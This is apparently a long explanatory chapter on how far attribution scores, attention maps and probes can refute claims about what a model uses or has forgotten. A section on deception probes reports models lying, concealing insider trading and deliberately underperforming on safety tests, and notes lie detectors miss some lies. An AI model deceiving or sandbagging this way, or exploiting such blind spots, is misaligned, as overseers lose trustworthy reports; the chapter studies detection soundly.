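Whether an unused feature can score above zero by chance depends on the algorithm. If the program fills in the missing features with the same random values before and after it adds feature j, an unused feature still scores exactly zero. If it draws new values each time, the two outputs will differ by chance. KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm, fits a single linear formula to all the features at once, as LIME does. This can give an unused feature a nonzero score, just as a regression rarely gives an irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero.

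The noise can be as large as the effect a researcher wants to measure. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how grouping numerical features into bins changed scores. In some conditions, binning changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME did.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the features with the highest scores would keep their ranks if there were no sampling noise. In the simplest case, the test resembles an ordinary comparison of two averages and requires the gap between the top two scores to be large relative to their combined uncertainty. They tried the tests on neural networks for five datasets, running two SHAP algorithms 50 times on each of 30 inputs per dataset. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but limiting errors left some rankings unverified.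 On a German credit dataset with a 5% limit, they could not verify even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs.

These tests compare features with each other, but an auditor who wants to refute a non-reliance claim needs to know whether one score differs from zero. The auditor can check this by dividing the score by its standard error. A score of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 is three standard errors from zero. An unused feature would score that far from zero by chance about 0.3% of the time. In an image with 400 patches, that rate produces about one false alarm, so the auditor must correct for the number of patches. Sampling noise shrinks with more samples, so an auditor who doubts a score can run the program for longer.

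Other researchers apply significance tests to the model's outputs instead of using attribution scores. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) replaces part of an input with plausible alternative content and checks whether the output changes by a surprising amount. The method aims to limit the share of false discoveries among the features it reports. In one photograph of two impala, LIME selected only the animal on the left. Replacing that animal changed the predicted probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, so it apparently contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Replacing the animal on the right lowered the probability to 0.307.

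Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, mask a feature with a reference value, such as its average, and record for each test case whether the model does better with the real value. If the feature were useless, the real value should help in no more than about half the cases, and the chance of it helping in 65 or more out of 100 would be less than 0.2%. They applied the test to a model that predicts credit card default and found that gender, marital status and age improved its predictions even after accounting for past payments. A lender who claimed that such a model didn't use these characteristics, all of which US lending law protects, would be wrong. The usual form of the test measures improvement in performance, so it can miss a feature that changes the output without making it more accurate.

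### Claims about behaviour near one input

Someone who looks at a patient's heat map usually wants to know whether the prediction for that patient would change if a marker were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

The proofs use hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that the model's output stays constant when feature j moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. The alternative is that the output varies significantly. A test takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm (type I error), and failing to reject a false one is a miss (type II error).

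The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output for x minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any such method, and any test that uses only its scores:

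specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who raises an alarm at random 30% of the time, without looking at the model, does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem's sensitivity and specificity are the values that a test can guarantee for every model in the class. The class must include piecewise linear functions, which neural networks built from the common ReLU unit can represent. No alarm from a test covered by the theorem has a guaranteed likelihood ratio above 1.

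Models with a single feature are enough to show why. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let x = 0.5. Every method that satisfies completeness then gives the feature the same score, f(0.5) minus the average of f over the baseline.

For f(x) = |x|, the output at x = 0.5 and the average output are both 0.5, so the score is 0. But any small change in x from 0.5 changes the output by the same amount, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the feature doesn't matter here.

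For f(x) = max(0, −x), the output at 0.5 is 0 and the average output is 0.25, so the score is −0.25. The function is flat for positive x, so the nonzero score comes entirely from its values at negative x.

Adding the two functions gives |x| + max(0, −x). Its score is also −0.25, but its slope at 0.5 is 1. A test that uses only the score must therefore treat the flat model and the sloping one alike. If the test raises an alarm with probability q at this score, its detection rate on the sloping model is q and its rate of correct silence on the flat model is 1 − q. Its guaranteed sensitivity is then at most q and its guaranteed specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1, as the theorem requires.

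Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. They fix any behaviour near x, then change the function further away until the average, and therefore the score, reaches the value they want. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be a sum of such functions.

This is consistent with the dummy property, which concerns what the model does across all inputs. The function max(0, −x) uses x when x is negative, so its score of −0.25 correctly refutes the claim that it never uses x. The score can't refute the narrower claim that x has no effect near 0.5, because that claim is true. For an X-ray, a nonzero exact SHAP score proves that some change to the marker would alter the model's prediction for some image or composite of images. It doesn't prove that a slight change to this patient's marker would alter this patient's prediction.

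Using both SHAP and Integrated Gradients doesn't help much either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. In its one-feature examples, completeness forces the scores to be identical. An auditor should not treat agreement between the two methods as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Zero scores and small changes

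Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that an auditor can miss a feature's influence even by averaging the size of its scores over many inputs. The score for |x| is zero only at particular inputs, but they constructed a model with two features, and data lying on a ring, where one feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring even though the output clearly depends on that feature. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, and the model's outputs there can be chosen to make the scores on the ring zero.

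Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a remedy. If a feature's score is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together, then the model does not use the feature on any of those combinations, and the converse also holds. To apply this, the auditor shuffles each column of the data table independently and calculates the scores on the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score then implies that removing the feature would have little effect, and this also holds for KernelSHAP. The method suits a table of loan applications better than X-rays, because shuffling every pixel separately would turn the X-rays into noise, and few people are interested in how a classifier treats noise.

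The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. At x = 0.5, the gradient is correctly 1 for |x| and 0 for max(0, −x). If δ is small enough, the function is nearly a straight line over that distance, so the slope describes it well. The gradient can fail over longer distances. For max(0, x − 0.6), the gradient at 0.5 is zero, yet raising x to 0.8 raises the output to 0.2. A nonzero gradient does refute the claim that the output is constant near x, but the output may change very little, as in a function with very small, steep ripples.

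### What a worst case leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that any given test will fail on some models in a rich class. It doesn't show that the networks people train are among them, and the result changes if the auditor knows more about the model. For example, if the model is linear, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. A nonzero score then proves that the feature affects the output near every input.

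In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much the auditor needs to know. They start with all the functions the model could be, keep those that give the observed prediction for x, and then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. An explanation is *non-trivial* if this last step rules out any function. It is *informative* only if it also restricts the predictions the remaining functions could make on a random sample of other inputs.

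Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have any slope at x and still make any predictions elsewhere. They become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if their depth is limited. The SHAP scores for x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required scores and still match any finite sample of predictions, by adjusting its output in tiny regions around the sampled points. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

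A valid refutation from the dummy property can therefore reveal very little. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, a nonzero SHAP score rules out every function that never uses the marker. But for any sample of patients, some function that uses the marker makes the same predictions on that sample as one that doesn't. To conclude that the marker affects many patients, the auditor has to assume that the network is reasonably smooth or test the network on those patients.

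Both papers prove which models can exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce them. If training almost never produces the functions that defeat a test, the test's alarms could still have a high likelihood ratio in practice, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they do. Günther and colleagues also restrict their results to tabular data and leave image classifiers for future work.

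### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues ran such experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy and compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores with the networks' actual behaviour on two tasks. The first, which they call recourse, was to tell whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, which a loan applicant might want to know about income. The second was to tell whether the output varies with a feature at all, which an auditor might want to know about a watermark.

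A score becomes a test once someone chooses a threshold for raising an alarm. Bilodeau and colleagues tried many thresholds and plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, a plot called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and a good test's curve lies well above it. The curves lay close to the diagonal, for instance in the tests for recourse on wine-quality data and for flat features on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Some tests were right more than half the time, but so is always giving the more common answer. If 80% of features vary, always answering "varies" will be right 80% of the time.

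These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived functions. But they concern local behaviour, and an auditor may be looking for a large shortcut that affects thousands of images. Researchers test that case by planting shortcuts themselves.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether the output varies near x, the auditor changes feature j at random within the distance δ, runs the model and repeats this n times. Any change in output is a counterexample, so the specificity is 1. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and ε is the scale of variation that the auditor wants to detect, the sensitivity is:

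1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

If ε is 1% of Lδ, 100 queries give a sensitivity of about 87%, and 228 give 99%. If L is a hundred times larger, reaching 99% takes about 23,000 queries for one feature of one input. A single changed output refutes the claim whatever L is, but for a large network the auditor may have no useful upper limit on L, and then can't tell how strongly a run of unchanged outputs supports the claim.

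## What attention weights and probes can rule out

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also examine them directly with attention maps and probes. Both tools can refute some claims almost beyond doubt. An attention weight of zero can show that no information flows through one route in the network, and a probe can show that the network still carries information its developer believes is gone. But people usually use them to test much broader claims.

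### What one attention head passes on

For each position in the input, an attention head computes a weighted sum:

- output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is the *value vector* of position j, a list of numbers that the head computes from the activation at that position, and αⱼ is the attention weight on it. The weights add up to 1. An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a term of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds a term of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

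*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured both attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, an early transformer language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The token that separates two paragraphs received very large weights, but its vectors were so short that it contributed little. For this token, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

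A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that training can solve this by giving one token a value vector close to zero, so that a head can put its weight there and change almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sinks had unusually short value vectors across five open-weight models. A high weight on an attention map may therefore mean that the head is contributing almost nothing.

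If an attention weight is exactly zero, that head passes nothing directly from that position, however long the value vector is. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the softmax, the usual formula for the weights, never gives an exact zero. Exact zeros come from *masks*, which block chosen positions in advance. A typical language model masks all later words in every head and layer, so its activations at the third word cannot depend on the tenth, and we can reject any claim that they do without measuring anything.

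A partial mask rules out less. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, each position can attend only to a limited window of the input, but information can travel further than one window over several layers. With a window of 1,000 positions, ten of these layers can carry information almost 10,000 positions.

A weight only close to zero rules out even less, because attention weights depend on the input. A head that puts almost no weight on one side marker might put a lot on a different one, so a near-zero weight doesn't show that swapping the markers would leave the output unchanged. Information from the marker may also have reached other positions in earlier layers.

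Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this mixing makes attention maps misleading. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They then blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect with the word's attention weight. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. They proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace them back to the original words, as one remedy. It raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, however, neither rollout nor their other method had a correlation with gradients above 0.14. Both methods ignore the lengths of the value vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*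 (2023) adds that parts of a layer other than attention also affect how information mixes.

An input can strongly affect a model's output while receiving almost no attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a number-theory task, in which each input position corresponds to a whole number. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces the activation at one position with one from another run and measures the effect. The position for 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight in the head they examined was below 0.01. The position for 11 was one of the two most attended, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

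### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued about attention maps before transformers became dominant. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

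Neither held consistently. Agreement between attention and gradients averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that didn't mix words before the attention step, agreement rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They also shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, which often had little effect on the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. In one negative film review, they moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the score. The exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction.

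In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention correctly ranked the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and reran the final layer, then repeated this with a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the decision. Next, they removed inputs one at a time, ranked by either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

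Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Finding other attention weights that give the same output for one text doesn't show that any trained network would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

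"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions, including the three described here. The first gave every word the same weight. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could explain little there. The second retrained the network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The third used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.

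For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, such a network scored 0.906, as good as the original. But its weights seem to have been less meaningful, because the simpler network scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of a model, but not those who want a plausible one.

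The two sides were partly testing different claims. If shuffling the attention weights leaves the output unchanged, this counterfactual test refutes the claim that the output depended on their original order. It doesn't refute the claim that the network used the word "waste", because a recurrent network may have spread information about the word across many positions before attention is applied.

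Brunner and colleagues proved that the problem also arises in transformers. For example, if the value vectors of three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 both give an output of 2. In general, if a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights usually give exactly the same output.

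### Attention maps in current models

The later literature mostly treats raw attention as a source of hypotheses. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered, when attribution methods are designed for that purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that raw weights are not enough to establish causal importance, and describes a shift towards changing or removing heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, partly because most of the earlier experiments used classifiers instead of models that generate text.

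Attention weights can be informative once researchers calibrate them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses them to predict which parts of a prompt influence a language model's response. The researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each prompt 32 times and measured how the probability of the response changed. From these results they learned one coefficient for each attention head, which determines how much that head's weights count. On new prompts, the weighted attention predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that remove parts of every prompt many times. Averaging the heads without these coefficients did poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

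The difficulty with uncalibrated maps is clearest in models that take both images and text. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten of these models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In four, a few image patches acted as sinks. At the layer where these sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention step's output. The patch with the most attention never lay on the object the question was about. The researchers then altered the sinks' keys, the vectors that determine how much weight a position attracts. The models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the patch with the most attention now fell on the right object in 16% to 72% of images.

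The Gemma-4 models also had bright sinks, but these had value vectors of ordinary length, and altering them changed the output much more. A bright patch can therefore influence the output in one model family and have little effect in another, and the map alone doesn't show which. In the four models with idle sinks, a bright sink is almost no evidence that the model relies on that patch (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because the patch would be bright whatever the question.

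### What a probe's success proves

Probes support a much stronger refutation. If the activations contained no information about a property, no rule applied to them could predict it better than chance on new cases. So a probe that reliably does better than chance refutes the claim that the information has been removed. This argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, so the developer can only object that the test was unfair, for instance because X-rays of the same patient were in both the training and test sets.

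Suppose a developer says that a classifier's activations no longer show which of two hospitals an X-ray came from. An auditor trains a probe and tests it on 1,000 new X-rays, half from each hospital, and it gets 560 right. The standard error for random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1000), or 1.58 percentage points, so 56% is about 3.8 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would score this high less than once in 10,000 tries.

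This doesn't mean that the activations reveal much about the hospital. For a property with two equally common values, an accuracy of *a* guarantees at least this many bits of information:

- 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

Complete knowledge would be 1 bit. An accuracy of 90% guarantees 0.53 bits, but 56% guarantees only about 0.01. If we allow for sampling error by using the lower 95% confidence limit of 53.4%, the guarantee falls to 0.003 bits. The probe result therefore refutes the claim that no trace of the hospital remains, but not the claim that almost none remains.

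A failed probe also doesn't confirm that the activations contain almost no information about the hospital, because the formula gives only a minimum. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the X-ray comes from the first hospital if they differ and the second if they match. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, would do no better than guessing, but a probe that multiplied the two numbers would always be right. A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not find the information.

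Accuracy reliably *below* chance also refutes a claim of removal, because reversing the probe's answers gives accuracy above chance. An auditor who tries a probe on 80 layers and reports the best result has to correct for testing all 80, as with the 50 regions of a heat map.

### What the probe learned for itself

A network computes its activations from the input, so they usually retain much of the input's information. A probe can therefore succeed even on a randomised network. Its success doesn't show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have computed it instead.

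A probe can be trained to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. It might do this by recognising "walk" and memorising that it is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points, while one that scores 96% and 90% has a selectivity of only 6. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more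 selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they mostly reward memorising, because they make "love" always a noun or always a verb, when in real text it can be either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. They plausibly can, because they identify the word.

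A single control run may also be unrepresentative. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions in the activations. Their scores differed more in spread than in average, so the paper compares a probe's score with the spread of each control's scores.

A probe with low selectivity can still refute a developer's claim that information is gone. Even if the probe only identified each word and looked up its label, the activations carried enough information to identify the word. Selectivity matters when the claim is that the network itself computed the parts of speech.

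### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the direction that probe uses from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. They run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how much worse it does. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. In BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property. Deleting information about parts of speech badly damaged BERT's ability to predict words, while deleting information about phrase boundaries had almost no effect.

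Kim and colleagues similarly removed information about the patient's sex from X-ray activations, but they retrained the disease classifier afterwards. Retraining tests whether a classifier needs the information, whereas amnesic probing tests whether the original model uses it, because the rest of the model is left unchanged.

If deleting a property does much more harm than the random control, the result refutes the claim that the model ignores the deleted directions. It doesn't quite show that the model uses the property, because the same directions may carry something correlated with it. For example, if one hospital had sicker patients, deleting information about the hospital would also delete some information about the disease.

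*Much Easier Said Than Done*, by Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, tests whether the units that linear probes pick out as most informative are the ones that matter to four image classifiers. Removing these units hurt performance only slightly, and only in some cases. When the researchers removed groups of units from many parts of the activation space, they found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and the units whose removal hurt performance. The units' selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than the probes did. The small effects don't prove that a network ignores the units that probes identify, since other units may carry the same information.

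### Claims that something has been removed

Probes are most useful for refuting developers' claims to have removed something. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg tested two research groups' methods for removing gender bias from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. These vectors had absorbed stereotypes such as an association between "nurse" and women. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest bias in the original vectors, trained a classifier on the treated vectors for 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. It identified the original bias of 89% of the words for one method and 97% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. By the formula above, 89% accuracy implies that the treated vectors kept at least about half a bit of information about a word's original bias. The vectors still contained bias that the developers'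 own measure did not detect.

Similar claims are now made about *machine unlearning*, which alters a trained language model to remove its knowledge of certain facts or texts. Developers usually check the result by asking the model questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer of unlearned models, then tested it on material it hadn't been trained on. The decoder recovered much of the sensitive content on three standard benchmarks. The paper concludes that unlearning methods mainly stop the model from expressing the knowledge and don't erase it. It also warns that a decoder that writes free text can recover content about a topic even when the model fails every multiple-choice question on it.

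A decoder that recovers facts from a model's activations can help refute the claim that the model has forgotten them, but the decoder may have learned those facts elsewhere. An activation after the question "Who wrote this book?" contains information about the question, so a decoder that had learned the answer from its own training data could supply it. Testing the decoder on facts held out of its training reduces this risk, but related facts in that training may still help it guess. A stricter control is to train the same decoder on activations from a model that never saw the material. If it does equally well there, its success isn't evidence that the first model remembers anything.

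*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for memorised text instead of facts. It trains a linear probe to tell a model's activations on a memorised software licence from those on a paraphrase in the same style. In the Pythia family of models, the signal was five to eight standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. This comparison rules out luck, but a probe that only recognised the licence's wording would also pass. The probe has to work on other memorised passages too to show that the activations carry a sign of memorisation.

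The most direct way to refute a claim that a model has forgotten something is to get the model to state it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) did this by changing only the prompt, so no trained decoder could have supplied the answer. Emphasising key words that unlearning seemed to have made the model neglect recovered about twice as much as an existing method that samples many answers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also recovered a substantial share of supposedly forgotten answers, often more easily with questions that require combining several facts. A developer who tested only simple, direct questions could therefore miss much of what remains.

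### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes can reveal when Llama-3.3-70B is lying. They trained one probe on responses to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. A random deceptive response scored higher than a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers called probes promising but not yet reliable enough to be a robust defence.

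When a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95. But if the model deceives in only one response in a thousand, then in a million responses the probe will flag 950 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of alarms will be correct. An alarm can justify reading a transcript closely, but it doesn't refute the claim that the response was honest.

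The 1% false-alarm rate also comes from ordinary chat. Honest answers about fraud, or a story with a liar in it, might set off the probe more often. If 20% of them did, an alarm on such a text would have a likelihood ratio of less than 5. An auditor therefore needs the false-alarm rate for honest responses to prompts like those in the audit.

It is also uncertain what the probe detects. Training it on responses to contrasting instructions may teach it to detect an instruction to lie, and it could then miss a model that lies without being told to. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested several lie detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they systematically missed some kinds, particularly lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone. An auditor would most want help with these lies, so a probe that detects no lying offers little reassurance.

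An alarm can more easily refute the narrower claim that a model doesn't know something. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) looks in a model's activations for answers that the model doesn't give. The paper distinguishes *concealment*, where a suitable prompt, password or trigger can still bring out the answer, from *erasure*, where none can. Its readout detected knowledge in models prompted to deceive or trained to underperform. To check such an alarm without trusting the readout, an auditor can look for a prompt that makes the model answer correctly.

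After two unlearning methods, the readout fell to the level seen for facts the model had never known. The paper acknowledges that a little further training can bring some of the knowledge back, so the low readout doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The decoders in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* also show that more powerful tools may find content that simpler checks miss.

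## Experiments on models whose flaws are known in advance

A warning from a probe or a heat map can refute a developer's claim only if the tool rarely gives one when the claim is true. Nobody can measure how often that happens on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what those models rely on. Researchers have therefore built models with known flaws. Some have learned nothing, and others have learned a shortcut that the researchers put into the training data.

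### Heat maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, one block at a time, from the output layer back to the input. At each of the 17 steps, they redrew the heat maps for the same photographs and measured how closely the new maps resembled the originals. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described what it had learned should have changed completely.

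Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same on every network and dataset the researchers tried. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. Another common technique, multiplying these maps by Grad-CAM maps, had the same problem.

After the researchers randomised several blocks, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable outline, but the positive and negative scores no longer fell in the same places. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Many heat maps show only the size of each score, and the bird visible on such a map comes largely from the photograph itself. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each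 pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels stand out against a black baseline even if the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model, and the two looked strikingly similar. They also analyzed a network with a single layer that slides one small filter across the image. They showed that even its plain gradients trace outlines, because units near an edge switch on and off in a distinctive pattern while units in a uniform area all behave alike.

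In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. They thought an analyst could easily mistake an Integrated Gradients map from such a network for a legitimate one.

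Everything a network learns is in its weights. If the map of an X-ray looks the same whatever the weights are, the side marker will be equally bright whether the classifier relies on it or ignores it. A bright marker then shows only that the marker has edges. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the map cannot refute any claim about what the classifier learned.

### Objections to the randomisation test

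Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using this test to rank methods. One of its measures of resemblance is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They proved that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible result on this measure. A method that returned random dots would therefore pass easily, because its pictures for the trained and the random network would be completely different. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.

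Their other objection is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomising one layer can leave the outputs nearly unchanged. A faithful map should then stay similar too. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and checked whether the output changed most when they blurred the areas with high scores on the maps. Guided Backpropagation and LRP clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of what the randomisation test would suggest.

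In the 2018 test, Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when no trained layers were left, so the argument about lower layers doesn't explain that result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a better defence of the method. It combined a digit and a shape in one image, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. So the method does respond to the weights, at least when the image contains something the network has learned to ignore. A photograph of a single bird may contain too little else to highlight.

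An X-ray with lungs and a side marker is more like the two-object images than the bird image. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published list of methods that passed or failed, and has to compare trained and random networks on the X-rays in question. Even how the random weights are chosen can matter, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

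Researchers still use the test, but sometimes draw conclusions it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This doesn't follow, because maps of random dots would also pass. The test can disqualify a method for a given task, but it can't show that the method's maps are faithful.

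### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to other tools. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests.

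The paper's counterpart to the salmon is BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then checked whether sentiment correlated with the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, which the researchers deliberately left uncorrected. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

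Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations found in the dead salmon, but not the probe's success on a BERT with random weights. Unlike the salmon, this BERT receives relevant information, because words like "awful" in its input reveal the sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error:** another sample, another random start or a proper correction for multiple tests would give a different result.
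- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, as when a linear probe looks for something the network stores in a non-linear form.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found in their "exclusive or" network.
- **Mismatch:** the researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they report that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

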